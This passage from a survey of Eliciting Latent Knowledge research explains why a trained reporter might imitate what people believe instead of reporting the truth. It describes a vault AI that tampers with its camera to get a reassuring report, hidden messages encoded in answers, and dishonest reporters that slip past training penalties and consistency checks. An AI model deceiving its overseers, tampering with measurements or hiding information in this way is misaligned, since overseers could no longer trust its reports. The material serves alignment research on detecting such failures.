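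This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can report things its labelers would get wrong. But the search finds whatever idea best fits the model's own expectations, which may not be the one its users want. Wen and colleagues show this failure with an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no reason to connect good poetry with the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

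The SmartVault has the opposite difficulty, because the model might find two ideas natural, "the diamond is in the room" and "the owner would think that the diamond is in the room". Both give a set of labels in which each label is easy to guess from the rest. Both can also avoid contradictions, since a careful person's beliefs are consistent even when they are wrong. The score favours whichever idea the model finds easier to infer, and there are no outside labels to correct that choice. The good results on misconceptions and blog posts may not carry over, because the internet contains plenty of text in which people correct misconceptions or bloggers mention their gender, but much less about attacks that nobody has noticed.

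*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, makes the connection with inductive bias explicit. It treats several methods that need no labels, including debate and the one by Wen and colleagues, as ways of finding the most coherent set of answers, meaning the set that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. Since a more probable set takes fewer bits to describe, the most coherent set also has the shortest description in the pretrained model's terms. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best measure of simplicity available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. That is a good reason to expect accurate answers on ordinary questions. But if a model has learned mostly from human writing, human mistakes may also have very short descriptions in its terms, so dropping the labels doesn't remove the model's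 own tendency to imitate.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) suggests that earlier tests of these methods were too easy. It tests methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions and then answer harder ones. Its datasets have problems that real tasks are likely to share. Some contain a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, some have far more examples of one answer than the other, and some include questions with no right answer the model could know. All the prompting and probing methods tested did worse with a conspicuous distraction. Some also did worse on unbalanced data, and they were often overconfident about questions of value. Combining several predictors helped with some of the distractions but did not solve the problem.

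What a person would say could easily be a distraction of this kind for a model trained on human text. Users would have trouble detecting this, because they wouldn't need the method if they had correct answers to compare with the model's. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

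## Whether a training penalty could favour honest reporting

When every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so training should favour whichever has the lower penalty. A penalty on complexity eventually favours the human simulator, because the translation can keep getting more complex as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would count against the simulator, and considered penalising reporters that answer slowly, that rely on late steps of the predictor's computation, that would work equally well with other predictors, or that give inconsistent answers. They found a possible way around each penalty, but some of the workarounds are much less convincing than others.

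### Penalising slow answers

Looking up an answer in the predictor should take less time than repeating a person's chain of inference, so designers could add the reporter's running time to its loss. In practice they would calculate the time from the network's design, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters.

But looking things up can be slow. In a predictor with ten trillion nodes, an answer might depend on a large share of them, and even a trivial operation on each would take a long time. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to check every cell of an object's pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as the objects get bigger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's.

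If there were a limit on how long a person's inference could take, the simulator would be faster than the translator for any large enough predictor, but there may be no such limit. Someone who sees an encrypted message could spend centuries trying to decipher it, and the world contains many such problems. A simulator that draws the best conclusions it can would always have more to do, so the translator, which reuses the predictor's inference, could remain faster however large the predictor is.

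This helps only if the training questions require difficult inference. An encrypted message that the predictor can't read either is no use, because both reporters will fail on it. The designers would need problems that the predictor solves, that a simulator can solve only slowly, and that people can still label correctly. Translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut available to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset like this, and they were much more hopeful about this approach than about their earlier attempts.

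Christiano and colleagues would also accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter contains a direct translator but sometimes takes dishonest shortcuts instead. If designers knew the shortcuts, they could supply them separately, train a translator that does well in combination with them, and then remove the shortcuts to get honest answers. Designers usually wouldn't know the shortcuts in advance, so they would have to search for them, perhaps with imitative generalization. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would typically produce such a reporter.

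### Penalising reliance on late steps

The predictor has to compute what happens in the room before it can compute what the camera will show. A direct translator can therefore stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, while a human simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last.

To exploit this, designers could penalise the reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, and for its own computation. Without the second penalty, a reporter could avoid the first by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself. The sample code by Christiano and colleagues combines the two penalties by giving the reporter only the random numbers from which the predictor generates its internal state. The reporter then has to recompute any value it uses, which takes longer for later values.

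Suppose a robber takes the diamond from behind a fake screen, and the screen rips some time after he leaves. The translator can answer "no, the diamond isn't there" once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator needs the footage through to the end to determine whether the owner will see the rip.

The penalty fails when the reporter can work out what the person will believe before it can work out the truth. If computing each further value takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save much of it by checking whether it already has enough information to settle the answer. An honest reporter would stop once it could establish that the diamond is in the room, but a faster one would also stop once it could establish that the person will think so.

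Now suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond on its pedestal. He is very competent and leaves no clue that anyone will ever find. He will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. When he tampers with the camera, it is still unclear whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that the owner won't believe he has, so the faster reporter immediately answers that the diamond is safe.

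Training would produce this shortcut only if it saved time on some of the labeled examples. It could save time on any example where the person is right and their belief is easier to predict than the fact. The search for plans could then make the problem worse, because this kind of tampering may be the only kind that gets a reassuring answer. The vault's AI might therefore choose a plan in which it does the tampering itself.

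### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th values in the predictor are equal. If it were attached to a predictor that used those values for something else, its answers would be gibberish. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would still give sensible answers with any predictor that stored these in the same way.

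Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with. The rationale is that a reporter that makes sense with very few predictors reveals a lot about the predictor. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only eight possible predictors would give sensible answers through a certain reporter. Once we know the reporter, we need only three bits to pick out the right predictor. This saves 997 bits, which offset some of the bits needed to describe the reporter.

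Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so the training procedure estimates how easy it would be to find another one. Alongside the real predictor, it trains the simplest alternative that still produces plausible answers through the same reporter. The penalty is large when the alternative is much simpler than the real predictor. The plausibility test must cover probabilities as well as individual answers. Otherwise, the simplest alternative would be one that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting happens, and almost any reporter would give plausible answers with it.

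Unfortunately, a human simulator can avoid the penalty with a small addition. It could store a description of the real predictor, check one or two randomly chosen values against it before each question, and give nonsensical answers if they didn't match. It would then work with exactly one predictor. The checks take very little time, so the only substantial extra requirement is space to store the description.

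That would be prohibitive for a predictor that takes a trillion bits to describe. But a very large predictor can still have a short description. A model of physics, for example, might apply the same few laws to a huge number of atoms. The translation could then be long even though the predictor's description was short. This combination may be unusual. Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty quite promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

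### Penalising answers that don't fit together

The penalties above all concern how a reporter works. Designers could also compare its answers across many situations. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across a set of plans, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some of the plans have a feature, X, that looks harmless. For example, the vault might repeatedly access one location in its memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering when X is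 present. A person can see X but doesn't know that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

When X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, while the person assigns only 2%. The human simulator takes its footage from the predictor and its explanations from the person, so in about half of these cases it has to explain footage in which the diamond looks safe. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely in advance, so the simulator attributes this footage to each about half of the time.

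| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault has tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | About 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | About 6% |

(Multiplying out the probabilities gives about 0.25% for the simulator's third figure. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, which is also far below 6%.)

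In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, though nothing in the vault makes one prevent the other. This false negative correlation arises because either one is enough to explain the footage, so a person who accepts one has no reason to infer the other. The direct translator doesn't reason backwards from the footage, and in its answers the two events are independent. Penalising strong negative correlations in cases like this would therefore favour honest reporting.

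A dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers across all the situations that the designers might compare, without knowing which ones they would choose. Telling the truth might be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues point to a similar effect in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A checker with limited computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

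They still think a simulator could probably pass. It could start with the person's answers, look for a correlation that would seem suspicious, and adjust the answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the footage. Most of this work depends on the person's model of the world, which may be tiny compared with the predictor.

The difficult part is determining which way the simulator should adjust, which depends on whether the person overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. Running the whole predictor several times would answer this, but it would take too long. A much smaller model might be good enough. If the person's model has *N* nodes and the predictor has a trillion times *N*, a model with 2*N* nodes could reveal some of the person's errors with almost no extra computation.

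Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy like this always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth, and people usually need something more, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. They call their own argument "very far from watertight". Even if such a strategy exists, it might take more computation than honest translation, and a penalty on running time could then rule it out.

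### Making honesty pay for itself

Before working on these penalties, Christiano proposed a method for a predictor that already contains a model of people. In his invented figures, the world model takes *N* bits to describe, an imitating answerer takes 1,000 more, and an honest answerer takes 10,000 more. The honest answerer's rules partly repeat what the world model contains about language, so Christiano wanted to describe language once, in the honest answerer, and use that to shorten the description of people.

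His model has two output heads attached to the same world model. One answers honestly and the other predicts what a person would say. The training procedure treats the parameters as if they were filled in over two stages:

1. The first stage fills in both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions.
2. The second stage fills in the rest, including those facts, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

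We can imagine filling in the second stage at random, and starting that stage again until the heads agree. If this works only a fraction *f* of the time, the condition saves log₂(1/*f*) bits, because it rules out all the other possibilities. The heads agree only if the people in the world model use language correctly. Christiano assumed that this would be as unlikely for randomly chosen people as for a randomly chosen honest head, so that *f* is 2^(−10,000). The condition then saves 10,000 bits:

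First stage: *N*/2 + 10,000 + 1,000

Second stage: *N*/2 − 10,000

Total: *N* + 1,000

An imitating answerer on its own also takes *N* + 1,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the two-headed model would take *N* + 11,000 bits.

In practice, a model trained with an ordinary simplicity prior wouldn't make this saving. To use the shorter description, it would have to search, every time it ran, for people who make the heads agree, which would be extremely slow. Christiano's method does the search during training instead. He hoped to do this without a complete training run inside every training step, by updating the two groups of parameters in turn, as researchers already do when they train two competing networks.

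At best, the method produces a tie. The saving can't exceed the length of the honest head, because training could always force the heads to agree by making one a copy of the other. The honest head can therefore recover at most its own 10,000 bits. The two heads also agree on every question in the agreement set, so that set doesn't favour the honest one.

Christiano suggested breaking the tie with a second, more careful labeling process, which catches some of the mistakes the simple one makes. One head has to match the careful labels, while the agreement condition uses only questions that the simple process gets right. Suppose that imitating the careful process takes 2,000 bits. Pairing an honest head with an imitator of the simple process still gives a total of *N* + 1,000, but two heads that both imitate the careful process give *N* + 2,000, so the pair with the honest head has the lower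 total by 1,000 bits.

This requires the careful process to produce correct labels and to be harder to imitate than the simple one. It also requires that a head imitating the careful process not save many bits by agreeing with a head imitating the simple one. Christiano described these assumptions as somewhat heroic.

### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger analysed the first part of the method in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first questioned whether honesty needed this help. He thought it very plausible that a world model that includes people would already contain enough information about language for the honest head to reuse. If so, an ordinary simplicity prior wouldn't favour imitation. This is a serious objection to the pointer argument, which assumes that the honest head has to specify its translation rules again.

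He also described two cases where the honest head couldn't reuse this information. The world model might represent people neuron by neuron, which would make their knowledge of language very hard to extract. Or it might represent their reasoning, including its mistakes, so the simplest way to reuse it would also copy the mistakes. For the rest of his analysis, he assumed that honesty did need help, and looked for dishonest models that the new method would favour.

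One difficulty is that the saving depends on having the model of people in the second stage, and arranging this might itself take bits. Christiano assumed a penalty on squared parameters, which favours spreading computation evenly over the available parameters, but real training may not behave like that. Hubinger suggested using a network whose two parts can grow freely, with a penalty proportional to their size.

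A dishonest model can also exploit the agreement condition by using the second head to impose a different condition. It could leave the whole world model to the second stage and require that the world model's conclusions never contradict each other. Very few randomly chosen world models would meet this requirement, so imposing it saves many bits. An honest model could require both consistency and agreement between the heads, but the two savings might overlap. If consistency already determines much of how people use language, agreement will save fewer than 10,000 bits, which is no longer enough to offset the bits needed to specify the honest head.

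The problem is worse if the condition applies specifically to the training data. A dishonest model could require the world model to predict one part of each training example from another part. That might determine nearly everything in the world model, including language, so that agreement between the heads would save almost nothing. Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging problem for Christiano's original version.

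He tried to repair it by applying the condition to all possible inputs instead of the training data. But on strange enough inputs, even a well-informed person's answer would differ from the honest one, so the heads should have to agree only on questions the person can understand. This requires a definition of "can understand". If it just means that the person gives the right answer, the condition has no effect, because it only requires the heads to agree where they already do. A better definition might take many bits to specify.

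The repaired version also rewards a world model for containing people whose behaviour is easy to predict. For example, predicting what somebody would do after living for a million years is complicated, so training might favour a model in which nobody chooses to live that long. Hubinger found a modification that doubles the penalty for this kind of distortion, but that may not be enough to prevent it.

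He called the most serious case "humans with rocks for brains". If the people in the world model understand nothing, the heads never have to agree about anything, and the condition is satisfied automatically. Training wouldn't select such people, because they would give the wrong answers to the training questions, but the possibility of them still makes the condition very easy to satisfy. The saving depends on how hard the condition is to satisfy, so the 10,000 bits are no longer available to offset the bits needed to specify the honest head.

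Hubinger regarded this as essentially fatal to the repaired version, which left a choice between two broken methods. He thought one way out was to require agreement on a large set of basic facts about the world, as long as someone could define that set without referring to people, which he didn't think would be very difficult. Even if this worked, honest reporting would only do as well as imitation, and the method would still need Christiano's tie-breaker.

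### The ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions to ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to handle the counterexamples ARC had already listed, not solve the whole problem. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

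Many entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. Designers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a simulator could use that state to pick at random among stories the person would find believable. Its answers would vary a lot without being more honest. Entries of this kind received at most an honorable mention, because ARC thought its earlier counterexamples already defeated them.

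The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for useful information by having another AI use its answers to do a task. ARC lists sixteen winning entries in this group. One, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, forces everything the model knows through a bottleneck of questions and answers.

In their design, the reporter sees the first part of the footage and the actions, and answers questions about the situation. A second network predicts the rest of the footage, but can learn about the situation only by asking the reporter. The designers train both networks to make the prediction accurate, using reinforcement learning to teach the second network which questions to ask. They also train the reporter on questions that people have answered, to keep its answers in ordinary language.

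Suppose the vault does something that no person would understand, and the camera later shows an unexpected result. A reporter that imitates human answers would pass on a human's misunderstanding, so the second network would predict the wrong footage. A direct translator would pass on as much of the truth as human concepts can express. The prediction loss should then favour the translator, even though nobody labelled the confusing cases.

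The second network could bypass the bottleneck simply by asking what the input was and then doing all the reasoning itself. The reporter could also hide information in its answers. It might use one phrasing to mean that the camera is broken and another to mean that it works, or answer arbitrarily when people don't know the answer. Twenty arbitrary yes-or-no answers can encode about a million messages. The three entrants proposed penalties for long answers, for unnecessary variety, and for questions or answers that another network could tell apart from human ones. They acknowledged that restricting length might make the predictions worse.

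The Alignment Research Center agreed that measures like these make hidden messages much harder to send, but didn't think they were always enough. Some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have little connection to anything a person can check. Avoiding questions about the moon wouldn't solve the problem, because whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts undetermined, including whether any tampering has happened. A reporter could choose its answers to these questions to suit the second network and still tell a story that a person would find consistent.

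Another prize went to the suggestion that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting a screen in front of the camera in half the time it took before. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. A direct translator would give much the same answer for the ninth and tenth robberies, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". But to penalise sudden changes, designers need a measure of how similar two situations are, and similar internal states in the predictor may not represent similar situations. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change that can reverse the meaning.

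ARC found ways around several other approaches too:

| What the proposal does | How a dishonest reporter could pass |
|---|---|
| Limits how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter reads | Fewer values may be enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compresses the predictor's state until it can answer questions but can't reveal the footage | The most efficient compression may store only what a person would conclude |
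| Uses the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then checks whether the consequences make sense | The reporter can treat the change as a coded instruction, and answer as a person would if told to imagine that fact |
| Lets the predictor hand over some of its work to a model that reasons with human concepts | The predictor can describe a fictional scene, such as a computer running the calculation it needs, to get the work done |

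Several entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters, each for a slightly more capable predictor. The first predictor would be simple enough that honesty would be the easiest solution. After that, making small updates to an honest reporter might always be easier than switching to imitation. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, because they expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest as it improves.

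The proposal may fail if a predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world. For example, a predictor that represents the Game of Life as moving objects might start to represent some regions as individual cells. The honest reporter then immediately needs a complete second translation, even if the predictor hardly uses the new representation yet. It may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new representation than to add this translation. The reporter would then be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor happens to store the relevant fact.

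Most of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, or that a large predictor can be arranged in an inconvenient way. They therefore don't show how often each proposal would fail on real predictors. ARC also said that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

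### From penalties to reasons

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, a person expects that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Either reporter's answers could match this expectation, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers match because the predictor represents diamonds as staying where they are, while the human simulator's match because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent.

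In a simple network, one neuron might represent the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another its presence at eleven. A strong connection between the two would explain why the translator's answers agree. Without such an explanation, we could establish that the answers are consistent only by running the whole system on many inputs and checking.

Training could look for a reporter together with a reason why its answers are consistent, and penalise long reasons. It could also favour reasons that depend on the predictor's structure over reasons that depend on the reporter's. Alternatively, we could treat consistency as evidence that the reporter has matched the predictor's concepts to the right human ones. This evidence would count for much less once we noticed that the reporter contained a procedure for making its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good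 account of what a reason is or exactly how training would use one.

They were still optimistic, and expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The three held different views about the odds. Christiano, who gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem. After the prize, about nine months into ARC's work on the problem, one of its researchers put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three. The researcher said that a simple trick now looked unlikely to work, but that ARC hadn't found any fundamental obstacle.

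ARC later took up the idea of reasons in its work on finding gliders and in the proposed tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. Neither is yet a training scheme that meets the requirements ARC set in 2021. The second half of the forecast for 2022 has proved more accurate than the first, because the attempts to design a penalty produced a detailed account of how each one could fail, but no penalty that reliably favours the direct translator.

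## Experiments that train on easy or trusted questions and test on hard ones

Researchers need experiments to find out how often a training scheme would fail on the networks people actually train. Nobody can grade a model's answers to questions that nobody can answer, so researchers use questions whose answers they know and keep those answers out of the training.

### What a fair test needs

Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict English and French text without a large collection of translations. People fine-tune it to answer questions in English about French sentences, using correct answers about grammar and word meanings, which they could find in a textbook or dictionary, but none about tone. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

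The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it knows something about tone. If it still answers questions about tone badly, the likely reason is that it hasn't learned to report what it knows. Most experiments on generalisation can't distinguish this from a failure to understand the new material. Christiano wanted to use three to five categories of question rather than a thousand, because he thought the real problem would involve only a few big jumps, such as from questions people can answer after a thorough analysis to questions they always get wrong.

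Christiano guessed that training on two categories wouldn't be enough for honest answers in the third. He thought success was much more likely if people also rejected answers of the wrong kind. Someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that a dictionary definition doesn't answer "Is the author angry or sad?" That would leave models that answer truthfully or make up convincing answers. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One reader of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that this extra training would probably make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem.

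Christiano didn't expect the models of 2021 to imitate human answers in the way he feared. He expected more ordinary failures first, and would have taken good results as a sign that imitation was the main remaining reason for pessimism. He also worried that the test was too easy, because the text that models learn from contains many honest answers to questions about French and hardly any convincing nonsense. A model might answer honestly because it has seen people do so, and that wouldn't help with questions that no person can answer. To avoid this, he suggested using a model that plays a game such as Go or StarCraft and training it to explain what is happening.

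An experiment can tell a direct translator from a human simulator only if the model knows the answers, it can predict the labeler's mistakes, and those mistakes appear in the test but not in the training data. One way to show that a model knows the answers is to train a probe on correct answers and check that the probe can read them from the model's activations.

### School questions and college questions

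Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether easy labels are enough. They used four sets of questions, which included school science, college mathematics and science, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Then they trained language models on the easy questions and tested them on the hard ones. In some experiments the training was just eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and in others it was fine-tuning or a linear classifier on the model's activations. They scored the result as:

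Gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after no training, and after training on hard questions. If a model got 50% right with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the score would be 80%, because training on easy questions produced 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on hard ones.

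The scores were usually between 70% and 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy questions were sometimes the better choice because people could collect more of them for the same effort or label them more accurately. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is.

This is good news for the naive strategy, with some reservations. The score compares easy training with hard training, so a model can score 100% and still get many hard questions wrong. The score also fell from 74% to 57% in Hase's *CHAI Presentation* when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was big enough.

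A later analysis, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, is less encouraging. It ranks the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models answered them, not by human opinions of difficulty, and finds that generalisation across difficulty levels is often limited. The two results may be compatible. If most models get a question wrong, the model being tested probably doesn't know the answer either, so learning to report what it knows won't help. Questions that are hard for humans are closer to the SmartVault case, where the owner doesn't understand things that the predictor does.

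Neither study distinguishes a model that reports what it knows from one that predicts what a well-informed teacher would say. Both models would do equally well on the hard questions, because the people who wrote the answer keys knew those answers too. The results are evidence against a cruder kind of imitation, in which a model trained on a child's schoolwork answers college questions as a child would.

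### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created cases where the truth and a person's answer differ. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In one dataset, Bob confuses east with north and thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. In another, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

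They then trained linear probes on the models' activations. In the most important test, they trained a probe only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested it on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. A probe that tracks the truth should contradict the model's output on Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, while one that had learned the correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test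 questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

The models still had the information, because a probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered the truth from the activations almost as well as it did for Alice (0.862 against 0.867).

Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes in the later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on trusted questions. This rule needs no labels for the hard questions. But they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers generalise better, and a different kind of model might need a different rule.

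Many probes would have fitted the training data, since Alice is always right. They would differ on Bob's questions:

| What the probe has learned to read | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Right | Right |
| What the model is about to output | Right | Wrong |
| What the person named in the prompt thinks | Right | Wrong |
| What Alice would say | Right | Right |

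The results count against the second and third of these, at least in the middle layers, but not against the last. Alice, the labeler in this experiment, also knows the answers to the hard questions, so a probe that simulated her would give the same results as one that tracked the truth. Telling the two apart would require test questions that Alice gets wrong.

The results also depended on the set-up. Most of the experiments fine-tuned only a small number of added weights. Training all the weights instead lowered the share of the gap that the best method recovered on hard questions from 76% to 69%. For Mistral 7B, the average over all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the questions came in ten or more wordings instead of one.

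The team also tried to detect when the model's output was untrustworthy, without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of the probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any question where the pattern was unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector can't have been reacting only to Bob's name, because it did noticeably worse on the datasets where the model had hardly learned to answer differently for him.

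Quirky models are still in use as a benchmark. *MechELK* (2026) includes them among its tests for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Measurements that can be faked

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the SmartVault, with one task that is a version of it in computer code. A vault is a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run several commands, and then three measurements check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive.

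The team first trained a model to predict the measurements, including faked ones. They also had a *trusted set*, made from simple commands that never lead to tampering, where the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted set*, some positive measurements are genuine and some are fake, and the training procedure has no labels to distinguish them. The goal is a detector that gives genuine cases higher scores than fake ones.

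| Task | What the detector should determine | Which measurements can mislead it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the vault still contains the diamond | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The best technique was far from perfect |
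| Text | Whether a passage meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten passage has three features that the condition would have added | One technique did notably better than the baselines, but well below the ceiling |
| Code | Whether a function is correct | Whether it passes its tests | Nothing clearly beat the baselines |

The ceiling was the performance of a probe trained with the true answers. Roger and colleagues say in some places that the techniques almost matched this ceiling on the diamond task, but in another that they did not come close.

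One simple baseline was the naive strategy of fine-tuning a model on the trusted set and hoping that it generalises. It did badly on the stories. A related method, which trained only a probe on the trusted set, scored significantly below 0.5 on them, so it tended to rate fake successes above genuine ones.

The most successful technique on the stories and the text looked for signs of tampering. If one measurement shows that the diamond has gone and the other two show that it is still there, something has probably interfered with them. The team trained a probe to recognise such cases and then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This works only if some tampering attempts fail and leave evidence behind. The text and code tasks had no cases with strong evidence of this kind, which Roger and colleagues considered unrealistic. But the probe would also have nothing to learn from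 if the robber were competent enough never to leave a clue that anyone would find.

These tasks separate a direct translator from a simple human simulator. The simulator reports whether all the measurements will be positive. The model has already learned to predict this, so imitation is easy. But the simulated person trusts every measurement. A more realistic simulator would account for tampering that a person could notice from the commands, and would be harder to distinguish from a direct translator.

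It is less clear that the models knew the truth. Roger and colleagues chose tasks where predicting the measurements seemed to require working out what had happened, but they had no simple test for whether a model did so. On the code task, even models trained with the true answers did poorly, so a failure to detect tampering is weak evidence about a model's honesty. The team also wrote the tampering into the data by hand, and a system that had learned to avoid detection would be a harder test.

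### Searching for truth without labels

The methods so far all use some trusted labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth with no labels at all. They completed each question with "yes" and with "no", recorded the model's activations for both versions, and removed the average difference between the "yes" activations and the "no" activations. Then they looked for a probe that gave each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), with the lowest value of:

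[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is low when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the model and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. The search doesn't identify which of its two groups contains the true statements, so the team used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

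They also began the prompt with a series of wrong answers to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was detecting something other than what the model was about to say.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that what the probe finds need not be truth. Let *h* be any feature that is 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. A probe can set p(yes) = *h* and p(no) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe gets a perfect score without containing any information about the truth.

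This proves only that such probes could exist. Which one the search finds depends on its inductive bias, and in practice it tended to find the most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes then perfectly separated the prompts by the added word, and their average accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

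In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, then gave her opinion of the review. The team chose this opinion at random. The label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was positive. A model that had learned to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, but the pattern was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

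A probe trained with correct labels worked well, so the information about the review was still in the model. But those labels disagreed with Alice about half the time. Training on labels from someone who shared her opinions would not have favored a probe that tracked the truth over one that tracked those opinions.

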